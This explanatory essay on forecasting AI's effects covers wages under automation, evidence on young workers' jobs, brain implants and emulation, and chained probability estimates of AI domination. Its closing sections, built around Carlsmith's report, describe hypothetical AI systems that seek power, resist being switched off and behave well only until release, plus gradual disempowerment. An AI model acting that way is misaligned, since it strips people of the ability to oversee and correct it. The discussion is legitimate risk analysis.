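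Comparative advantage determines who should answer the phones, but not what they are paid. If an employer can rent a chip to answer calls for $2 an hour, it won't pay a person more than that for the same work. Restrepo adds that full specialisation fails when one trading partner is very large. With enough chips, AI reviews all the contracts and answers calls too, so its costs set the price of a call.

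Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare a superhuman AI trading with people to people trading with ants. The AI might still trade with people because its time has other uses. They suggest that Restrepo's paper is a formal version of this argument. His formulas show how little people might earn from this trade.

### Working out the cap on wages

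In Restrepo's model, the most a person can earn for an hour's work is

price of an hour of compute × hours of compute needed to do the same work.

Assume that a chip-hour costs $2. The cap then depends on how many chip-hours it takes to replace one hour of human work:

- 0.1 chip-hours: $0.20 an hour
- 1 chip-hour: $2 an hour
- 10 chip-hours: $20 an hour
- 100 chip-hours: $200 an hour

The cap would therefore ruin a worker's living standard in the first two cases and do no harm to most workers in the last. Restrepo assumes a brain does between 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP per second, and a modern AI chip does very roughly 10^15. If replacing a worker took a whole brain's worth of compute, it would need between one and a thousand chips, and the cap would be between $2 and $2,000 an hour. Much paid work, such as adding up a spreadsheet, probably needs far less compute. If demand for chips pushed the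 rent to $20 an hour, every figure in the list would rise tenfold, so expensive compute benefits workers who compete with AI.

Restrepo's formula also gives a rough timetable for labour's share of national income. Once AGI exists, that share can't exceed

H / (Q + H),

where H is the compute it would take to replicate everyone's work and Q is the compute in machines. With 8 billion people at 10^16 FLOP per second each, H is 8 × 10^25. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10^22 for the world's AI compute in 2025, so the ceiling on labour's share is still above 99.9%. Machine compute would have to grow 8,000-fold to bring it down to half. If it tripled every year, which is an assumption, that would take about eight years. With the lowest brain estimate it would take six years, and with the highest about twelve. A thousandfold disagreement about the brain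 moves the date by only six years because the growth is exponential. Slower growth in compute would matter more, since doubling each year instead of tripling stretches eight years to thirteen.

### Where the cap might fail

Labour's share of income can go to zero while pay rises, if the economy grows faster than pay. Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off than in an economy without AGI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce as before and earn their old wages. The argument is weaker than it sounds because it covers only the sum of all wages, so many people could still lose. It also compares the future with an economy in which computers do no work, so it allows wages to fall after partial automation has raised them. In the table, the wage falls from 4.7 at 70% automation to 1, where it started.

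The zone without AI would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid it for both. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if such resources stay scarce, but he expects AI to help expand their supply. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals to their model, growth eventually stops and wages collapse.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* challenges a different assumption. Moravec observed that seeing, walking and handling objects feel easy to people but take machines enormous amounts of computation. If physical bottleneck work needs much more compute than office work, people could keep doing it for a long time, which would keep labour's share of income above zero. The share would stay above zero permanently only if compute stopped growing or no amount of it could do the work, but even a temporary delay may last beyond the end of a forecast to 2045.

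### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence that AI has started to replace workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of records from the payroll company ADP. The study followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could do.

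They found no general loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young workers did much worse. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Since

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

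The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, as the rate at which exposed young workers left their jobs fell. Base pay hardly changed, though the data exclude bonuses and shares. Employment fell in occupations where people ask Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them. It didn't fall in the same way where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work, although data from later releases of Anthropic's index make this second result less clear.

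Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and some of their checks weaken the case that it did. Their estimate of the gap between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed falls from 18 percentage points to 9 once they account for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Differences in education could explain some of the gap without AI, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted schooling. They could also be part of how AI caused it, if AI is best at what colleges teach.

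The size of the effect may also be specific to ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large Census survey of households. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial firms, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Young people may also have found jobs at new, small firms, which the payroll sample mostly misses.

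### The remote-work explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) blame working from home. A firm spends time supervising a junior employee and benefits later from what the employee learns, but remote work makes supervision harder and learning slower. The jobs that people can do from home are also largely the jobs that AI can help with (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77).

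Lambert and Schindler's data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. High exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict, on their own, a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When both are included in the same calculation, the remote-work effect remains and the AI effect shrinks sharply, often to something indistinguishable from zero. The two measures are so similar that their effects are hard to separate, and the effect tends to be attributed to whichever has less measurement error. Lambert and Schindler tested for this with simulations and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result.

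The timing also supports their case. The junior share of hires began falling in early 2022 and was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, as David Deming notes in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in remote-friendly jobs earn less than others, but found no consistent harm from AI exposure, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026).

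Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran Lambert and Schindler's test on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They also found the gap among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, where remote work is a poor explanation. Exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic, but by November 2022 they had fallen back to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs. They then fell about 17 points further, which the end of the boom can't explain.

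AI is therefore a likely contributor, but the size of its effect is unknown. The two explanations may also overlap, because firms that went remote were more likely to adopt AI later.

Data on which firms use AI would help to show whether AI has reduced junior hiring. The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Just under 4% reported using it to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 9% in mid-2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the reported share rose by more than half. Most of that jump comes from the new wording, so joining the two series would give a misleading picture of growth. The survey counts firms, most of them small, whereas close to half of American workers say in other surveys that they use AI. The Bureau's survey doesn't record the age and occupation of each firm's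 staff, so it cannot show whether the firms that adopted AI are the ones that stopped hiring juniors.

### More code, few more products

In software development, bottlenecks seem to limit how much AI raises finished output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, so that undetected AI use in the comparison group would not hide the effect. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to code) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

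People still have to review and release the code. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage at 0.25. To see how tight that is, suppose that code and review matter equally, which is an assumption, and that AI multiplies the code by X while review stays the same. Output is then

[½ × X^(−3) + ½]^(−1/3).

Output rises by 24% if X is 2.8 and by 26% if X is infinite. Nearly all the benefit is therefore reached by the time X is 2.8, and more code beyond that adds almost nothing until people or AI systems review it faster.

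Customers may be another bottleneck. New apps have multiplied in several online stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps has not grown. The study covers mainly public code and provides little evidence about quality or about software that companies write for themselves, so it may miss some of the gains.

Forecasts for the whole economy depend on similar multiplications. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that doing so would save about 14.4% of their cost:

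0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.7%.

Acemoglu estimates that AI's total gain in productivity over a decade will be very small. If AI instead affects half of all tasks, half of those are worth automating, and the saving is 30%, the same calculation gives a gain of 7.5%. Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of early chatbots and image recognition, so his figure is best read as a forecast for a world in which AI stopped improving soon after 2023.

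### Signs that would separate the outcomes

A few years of data on jobs and pay fit both lasting augmentation and the early part of displacement. In the table above, pay has more than tripled by 50% automation, and nothing up to that point shows that it will peak at 70%. Falling pay is just as hard to interpret, since wages on Korinek and Suh's fourth path collapse and then recover. Bank tellers kept their jobs for decades before online banking cut their numbers. A forecaster has to look for indicators that develop differently under augmentation and displacement.

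One indicator is whether pay keeps up with output. In the table, workers' share of income has dropped to 65% by the time the wage peaks, so a falling share gives an earlier warning than falling pay. On the fourth path, pay grows in line with output again once workers are scarce. Comparing industries exposed to AI with others is more informative than watching the national figure, which also moves for other reasons.

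The age of the workers affected can also help show whether AI assists or replaces workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people get from books and courses, and complements what they learn from experience. If so, the employment gap should stay among the youngest workers, and those who are hired should be safe. Displacement would look more like firms dismissing experienced people in exposed jobs, but leaving rates have so far fallen. If the gap moves up to people in their late twenties, that would be little evidence of displacement, because the young people whom firms didn't hire in 2023 are now that age. The Stanford team publishes monthly updates that a forecaster can use to track the gap.

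In software, the key measure is how much of the extra code reaches users. With the earliest tools, which complete a line as the programmer types, releases rose by 10% and commits by 36%, a ratio of 0.28. With all the tools together, releases rose by 30% and commits by 180%, a ratio of 0.17. People therefore became a tighter bottleneck after the newer tools arrived, as expected if AI is augmenting workers. If the ratio started to rise while firms employed fewer reviewers, AI would also be taking over the stages that people now handle. This may appear first at AI companies, which already automate much of their code review.

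Restrepo's cap can also be tested in trades where people sell small pieces of work, such as translation. If the cap binds, the price of human work should fall toward the price of AI work of the same quality, and then move with the price of compute. If clients keep paying people several times the AI price, either the AI version is worse or clients value having a person do the work, and a forecaster would need to find out which.

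Researchers could settle the dispute about remote work by following firms that order staff back to the office. If junior hiring recovers there and not at similar firms that stay remote, Lambert and Schindler are right that remote work explains much of the decline. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for detailed data on AI use in workplaces so that researchers can separate its effects from those of remote work. The payroll data can't provide this, because ADP removes firms' names before the Stanford team sees the data.

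## Estimating the chance of merger from brain technology

To forecast whether people will merge with AI, it helps to work out what the technology would have to do and how close it is to doing that. Payroll records can't show merger, because someone with a brain implant might keep the same job at the same pay. A *brain-computer interface* connects a living brain to a machine, usually through electrodes, while brain emulation would copy the brain. Some people also count close dependence on ordinary AI systems as merger, and that needs no new brain technology.

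### Implants in 2026

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, first put an implant in a person in January 2024. According to Reuters, it had 21 participants by January 2026, up from 12 the previous September. In November it counted more than 30 and had permission from US regulators to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial whose results a company uses to apply to sell a device, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The implant is still experimental. In *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025), Neurotech Reports judges that Neuralink leads in funding and publicity but is far behind earlier entrants.

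Each Neuralink implant has 1,024 electrodes on fine threads, and many of the electrodes have failed. Only 10 to 15% worked in the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, and 39% in the second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies entirely on Neuralink's announcements, reports the company's claim that the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants after it changed its methods.

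BrainGate, a university research group, has a typing implant that detects the finger movements a paralysed person attempts. Software turns them into letters, and a language model cleans up the text. Two people used it at home, and the faster one typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Other implants decode attempted speech.

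| Implant | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| BrainGate, handwriting (2021) | 18 |
| BrainGate, typing (2026) | 22 |
| Neuralink, typing, best result | 40 |
| Stanford, attempted speech (2023) | 62 |
| Neuralink's target | 140 |
| Ordinary conversation | about 150 |

Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives Neuralink's target. Brain implants greatly help people who can't move or speak, but none yet gives a healthy person a new ability. The implant of Neuralink patient Noland Arbaugh detects the hand movements he intends and moves a cursor, which he uses to operate the same apps as everyone else. Vance's claim in *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story, that Arbaugh has AI "fused right into his brain" is therefore inaccurate.

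The merger question proposed earlier was whether ten million people without a medical need would have an implant by the end of 2050. Going from 30 people to ten million takes about 18 doublings, or one every 16 months for 24 years. Neuralink has grown at roughly that pace this year, but all its participants are patients, so the number of people with an implant and no medical need is still close to zero. Cochlear implants took almost forty years from their approval in the 1980s to reach about a million users. Laser eye surgery and breast implants would be a more hopeful reference class, since millions of people have bought them without needing them, but they are cheaper and safer than brain surgery, and buyers know what they will get.

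### How many neurons an interface needs

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface* calls this a much slower version of Moore's law, the trend in computer chips. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Starting from 1,000, recording all of them would take

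log₂(86 billion ÷ 1,000) ≈ 26.4 doublings,

26.4 × 7 ≈ 185 years.

That puts full coverage in about 2211. Recordings in animals have already outpaced this trend, though. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the data rate of neural recordings, counting both the number of neurons and how often each is measured, has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every 2.6 years. The largest recordings now cover about a million neurons in a mouse.

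Researchers get those numbers by engineering neurons to glow when active and filming them through a microscope, which nobody can yet do safely in a healthy person. The method is also too slow to catch many individual signals. In people, electrode counts rose from 96 in the first BrainGate implant in 2004 to 1,024 in Neuralink's in 2024, a doubling every six years, which is close to the old trend. Both rates could slow, because electrodes displace tissue and electronics give off heat. Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits may cap the number of neurons anyone can record at once.

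Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, suggested that molecular biology may advance even faster than computers, which is a reason for optimism. The "ticker tapes" are molecules that would record each neuron's activity inside the cell. Someone would have to take the cell out to read them, so they would be more useful for copying a brain than for connecting a living one to a computer.

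An interface may work with far less than full coverage. Arbaugh controlled a cursor well with 100 to 150 working electrodes. Merging into one mind presumably needs more. One possible yardstick is the bundle of about 200 million fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, because when surgeons cut it to treat severe epilepsy, each half can act on information the other doesn't have.

| From | To | Doublings | At 7 years each | At 2.6 years each |
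|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 neurons | 86 billion, the whole brain | 26.4 | 185 years | 69 years |
| 1 million neurons | 86 billion, the whole brain | 16.4 | 115 years | 43 years |
| 1,000 neurons | 200 million, the link between the halves | 17.6 | 123 years | 46 years |

Every date in the table falls well after 2045, the year Kurzweil predicts for merger. The benchmark in the last row is only a guess, and a much smaller number might be enough if the brain learned to use the connection well.

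### The bandwidth argument

Neuralink's long-term aim is "symbiosis" with AI. The thinking behind it is that people think quickly but speak and type slowly, so a wider channel would let them keep up with machines. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech have cast doubt on this by estimating how fast people make choices that affect the outcome of a task. A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so she transmits about

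10 letters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Zheng and Meister found rates of around 10 bits per second across tasks as different as typing, moving and memorising. If the limit is in the brain rather than the fingers, more electrodes won't raise it much. Zheng and Meister joked that typing through a far larger Neuralink implant might be about as fast as a phone call.

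So far the implants fit this estimate. Neuralink says several of its participants control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, the same rate able-bodied people reach with a mouse. Its target of 140 words a minute is about 12 bits per second. In *Clinical Study*, its rival Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second for its own device, but that figure comes from a benchmark test of how much information the hardware can carry. It doesn't show that anyone could produce 200 bits of choices a second.

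Critics of the 10-bit figure object that it leaves out most of what the brain does. Catching a ball or keeping one's balance takes a constant stream of fine corrections, and the measure ignores any that don't change the result. Jiang accepts this but thinks it supports Zheng and Meister. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn a few times a second, and relies on practised movements, touch and the cube's mechanism to carry out each turn. The decisions are the slow part, and an implant would not obviously speed them up. Jiang also points out that every existing estimate comes from people using their bodies, so nobody has ruled out a faster stream of plans inside the brain. Jiang's article is one researcher's argument and has no new data.

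Jiang also points out that an implant with more electrodes could pick up words that a person is considering, reading silently or trying to suppress. A word counts as something she said only if she chose it, so past some point her output speed is limited by how fast she can confirm what the machine has decoded.

The argument also applies to sending information into the brain. Jiang doubts that anyone could upload a pianist's skill, because it depends on the shape and strength of the player's hands, though the article leaves open whether an implant could write facts into the brain. Healthy people can already take in information quickly by looking at a screen.

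These disputes can go into the forecast as a conditional probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that some country lets healthy people buy an implant by 2040. If it does, there is a 20% chance that the implant offers them something a phone can't, and in that case a 40% chance that ten million people have one by the end of 2050. The result is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 4%.

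Most of the disagreement is about the middle figure. Somebody who shares Musk's view of bandwidth might raise it to 80%, which would make the estimated chance of merger 16%.

### Copying a brain

An emulation has to reproduce the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. Companies may well sell such models as a form of uploading, and a forecaster should decide beforehand not to count them as emulations.

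Emulation requires a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity and a computer model that fits both. To make the map, researchers slice up a dead brain and photograph it under an electron microscope. The first such map, of a worm with 302 neurons, appeared in 1986. It cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100. At that price, a human brain would cost

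86 billion × $100 = $8.6 trillion.

The cost of mapping a neuron has halved roughly every five years since 1986. Ten more halvings, by the 2070s, would bring the cost of mapping a human brain under $10 billion, which a government might pay. But this estimate starts from a zebrafish's $100 per neuron, and human neurons would cost more because they are far larger and more tangled. AI has been speeding up the work, though. In 2018, reconstructing one fly neuron took about 11 hours of human work. By 2021, software did the tracing, and a person needed 19 minutes to check each neuron.

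The largest finely mapped piece of human brain is one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

Mapping a brain's wiring is the easier part of emulating it. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and nobody knows how to work out from the wiring alone what each connection does. Scientists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for four decades, and their models reproduce only some of its basic behaviour. This is probably the best single precedent for judging whether a human emulation would soon follow a human brain map. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so a large increase in money or in AI researchers could speed up progress.

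The closest thing to an expert forecast is a survey of 67 people in early 2025 by Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*. They asked about *digital minds*, meaning computer systems with subjective experience, and set the bar at roughly a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed. The median answers were:

| Digital minds exist by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
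| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Very little of this is about merger. The participants gave median probabilities of 50% that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system, 15% that it would be a brain simulation, and 20% that there would never be one. They thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience, but expected them to arrive late, probably after AGI. One participant noted that the European Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, had fallen short of its goals. The 15% is therefore too high as a forecast of brain simulation by 2050. It could be too low as a forecast of whether brain simulation will ever happen, because it doesn't count simulations that arrive after another kind of digital mind.

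Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously. The median answer for 2040 was 50% among AI research and policy experts and 15% among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so the gap may be chance, but it is in the direction we would expect from that bias.

Emulation also doesn't clearly count as merger, because the scan destroys the brain and the result would be a software copy. Forecasting cannot settle whether the copy is the same person. Other people would live alongside such copies, and cheap copies might compete with them for work.

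### Dependence on AI outside the body

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that if he always carries it and trusts it without checking, the notebook is part of his mind. By that standard, some people who rely on a chatbot in the same way may already have merged with it.

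Altman took a similar view in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge". He wrote that the merge had already begun, since phones, social media feeds and search engines were shaping what people do and think. He thought it could take the form of electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot.

With this definition, the probability of merger by 2030 is close to 100%, and without it, close to zero. Neither number contains much information about the future. A forecast of something measurable would be more useful, such as how much worse experienced lawyers or programmers do after a month without AI. If they recover quickly, the AI was a tool that augmented them.

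### Whether the human part still decides

Musk and Altman both present merging as a way for people to avoid being left behind by AI. Altman called it probably the best case, arguing that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. This raises the separate forecasting question of whether the human part of a merged mind would still control it.

In a merged system, a human part that makes ten yes-or-no decisions a second could still direct a machine part that makes a million. People would make only about one decision in every 100,000, but a few decisions matter far more than the rest. Ten bits a second over a sixteen-hour day comes to about 115,000 words, which is enough for very detailed instructions. Jiang's Rubik's cube is also a good model of a slow part directing a fast one, since the solver's fingers do most of the work but are not in charge.

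Unlike fingers, an AI system might have plans of its own and solve the cube better than the person it is joined to. In chess, a human partner eventually made the team worse by overruling the computer, and a merged mind whose human part kept a veto could have the same problem. Its rivals would include AI systems that don't have to wait for a human. Anthropic's Claude sessions already spend most of their time waiting for people, and an implant that reads choices at 10 bits per second would shorten the wait only a little. People could remain part of the system without deciding anything, much as mitochondria remain part of the cell. Laws that require human approval would protect people's say in decisions better than electrodes would, and would work just as well for people without implants.

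BrainGate's typing implant already has a simple version of the problem, because its language model can change what the user tried to type. She can read and correct each word at 22 words a minute, but at 2,000 words a minute, about eight times as fast as people read, she would have to trust the model. Her control would be harder to verify if the implant also sent signals into her brain, because the implant could then influence what she wants as well as carry it out.

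Merging would also have to happen early enough to help. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Even at the faster rate in the table above, implants would not reach 200 million connections until the 2070s. Superhuman AI researchers might make that possible much sooner, but people would then depend on AI to design the implants meant to help them keep up with it, and they would need some way to check the design.

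Forecasters can look for evidence on control without waiting for brain implants. Researchers could record how often people who work closely with AI reject its recommendation, how often their own choice then takes effect, and how often that choice turns out better. If people almost never overrule the system, or get worse results when they do, a faster connection to it would be unlikely to give them more control.

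## Estimating the chance that AI dominates, step by step

Forecasters have no trend line to extend for AI domination, so they usually estimate its probability by multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities, as in the brain implant estimate above.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain of this kind comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), who wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* at Open Philanthropy a year after Cotra wrote her forecast there. It concerns AI systems that beat the best people at some kind of work that brings power, such as science, military planning or persuasion. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and understand what having more power would let them do.

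Carlsmith worries about such systems because power helps with almost any goal. An AI system told to cure a disease would do better with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off. Unlike a damaged nuclear plant, such a system might resist the people trying to contain the damage. Ben Garfinkel, one of the report's reviewers, was sceptical that the tendency to seek power would be so general, and thought developers might find it easy to train out.

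The chain ends in 2070:

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build these systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
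| The problem grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An *existential catastrophe* is an event that drastically reduces the value of the future humanity could have. Carlsmith rounded the total to 5%, which is also the median estimate for a similar outcome in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. In May 2022 he raised his figure to more than 10%.

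The 40% for the third step is the hardest estimate to argue for or against. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling the aims behind it, and a system might behave well only until its release. But Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to catch many faults, and companies to fear lawsuits and regulators. He equated the $1 trillion of damage in the fourth step with about six Hurricane Katrinas, and thought smaller accidents would probably come first and give people a reason to act.

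The sixth step is a value judgement. Domination, as defined here, has already happened by the fifth, so the relevant total is 5.4%.

The first step looks much more likely now than it did in 2021, and it is nearly certain if the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But increasing the probability of that step to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises the final estimate only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Faster progress has a larger effect if it also changes the later steps, for example by leaving less time to learn how to build safe systems.

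Small changes to every step greatly affect the final estimate. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Few people can tell whether they would give a step like the third a 40% or a 50% chance. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, his estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

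### What the reviewers disagreed about

A dozen reviewers gave their own figures, and their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Readers can use the chain to see where such differences come from.

Aschenbrenner, for instance, gave the same figures as Carlsmith for the second, third and fourth steps, but reached a total of 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's.

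| Step | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build the systems by 2070 | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Nearly everyone permanently loses power | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |
| The loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |

The three ratios multiply to about 10. Aschenbrenner's 25% for the first step was a forecast about technology, and it now looks too low. On the second row, he thought people could correct most failures because there would be many competing developers, good computer security and help from other AI systems. The last row is partly about ethics, because he thought the values of the AI systems in charge might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours. Without that row, the ratios multiply to about 5.

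In 2023 a group of *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, worked through the same chain. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three steps (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower ones for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). They expected developers to build unsafe systems but people to cope with them, and they put the overall probability at 1%. Carlsmith moved only slightly towards them, because their written reasons hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust them on a question about the distant future.

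### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

Someone who is 90% sure of each of six steps should give the conclusion a probability of only

0.9^6 ≈ 53%.

If each of the six steps has a 50% chance, AI has a 1.6% chance of dominating. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver similarly used six stages to estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, and Trump won it. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the *multiple-stage fallacy*. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's argument and replies to it.

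Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier steps happening. If Trump had won the first three stages, an observer would have learned that he was a much stronger candidate than she had thought, and should have expected him to win the next one too.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that controlling AI is hard, in which case each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening. There is an 80% chance that it is easy, and then each has a 40% chance. Before anything happens, a forecaster would put each step at

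0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%.

Multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the true probability is

0.2 × 0.9^6 + 0.8 × 0.4^6 ≈ 11%,

about seven times as much. Once five steps have happened, control is almost certainly hard, and the forecaster should put the sixth at 87%.

Yudkowsky also argues that people avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who wants a small answer can get one by adding steps. In his view, an event can often happen in several ways, while a chain of steps covers only one. The reviewers' figures partly fit these criticisms. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' median answers multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate, though the product of a group's medians can differ from its median for the total.

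Kaufman accepts that imagining earlier steps is hard, but thinks the method usually improves a forecast. Businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will buy something by estimating the share who get through each stage, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. Breaking the event up also makes people notice what has to go right, which they tend to forget when they make plans. Carlsmith similarly replies that an argument with few steps can still depend on many things. A forecaster who guesses the conclusion directly may never notice them, and leaving them out can push the estimate up.

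A list of alternative routes can mislead in the same way. Six independent routes to disaster with a 10% chance each give

1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 47%

for at least one of them. If 10% is simply the smallest number that feels reasonable, adding routes will make any disaster look likely.

Carlsmith checked for this bias by cutting his chain to three steps and still got 5%, but the test was weak because he was already used to his original numbers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same three steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even that was a little low. He argued that survival is the outcome that requires many steps, because people would have to build safe AI, build it in time and stop anyone else from building the unsafe kind. If there were six such requirements at 90% each, humanity would have a 53% chance of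 surviving.

The estimate depends heavily on which outcome a forecaster treats as the default. An easy check is to write one chain of steps for domination and another for lasting human control. If the two probabilities add up to far more or less than 100%, at least one chain is wrong or leaves out ways its outcome could happen.

### Losing control without a takeover

Carlsmith's chain covers only AI systems that seek power against people's wishes. Another reviewer, Ben Levinstein, wanted more attention to the possibility that people would hand power to AI voluntarily. This is close to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which economies, cultures and states no longer need people and so stop serving them.

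People also influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. The influence they have because they are needed is easier to miss, since nobody has seen a society without it.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. People earn money by producing things and spend it on what they want, which guides what companies produce. If AI does the work, wages stop and most people lose their say in what the economy makes. Students and employers also stop paying for training in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines harder to do without.

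Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich through shares or government payments but direct an ever smaller part of the economy. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving them struggling to afford necessities while the economy booms.

Culture has depended on people because stories, beliefs and fashions had to pass through human minds to survive. An idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas, and keep people company. An idea could therefore spread because it holds attention or sells something, with much less need to benefit anyone.

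States have depended on their people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This has never guaranteed decent government, but it has limited how badly a state could treat its people before it started to fail. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI in place of police and officials would no longer face that limit.

People usually restrain one of these institutions through another, for example by voting for laws that restrict companies or using newspapers to expose ministers. The argument is that AI would weaken all three at once. Companies that profit from replacing workers would lobby governments, and a public that gets its news and friendship from AI would find it harder to organise against them.

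Critics reply that people would still own the companies and the AI systems. If those systems did what their owners asked, the economy would keep serving human wishes, and anyone worried about losing influence could ask a very capable AI for advice. On this view, gradual disempowerment would happen only if the AI systems didn't do what people asked, which is Carlsmith's worry, or if too few people owned them.

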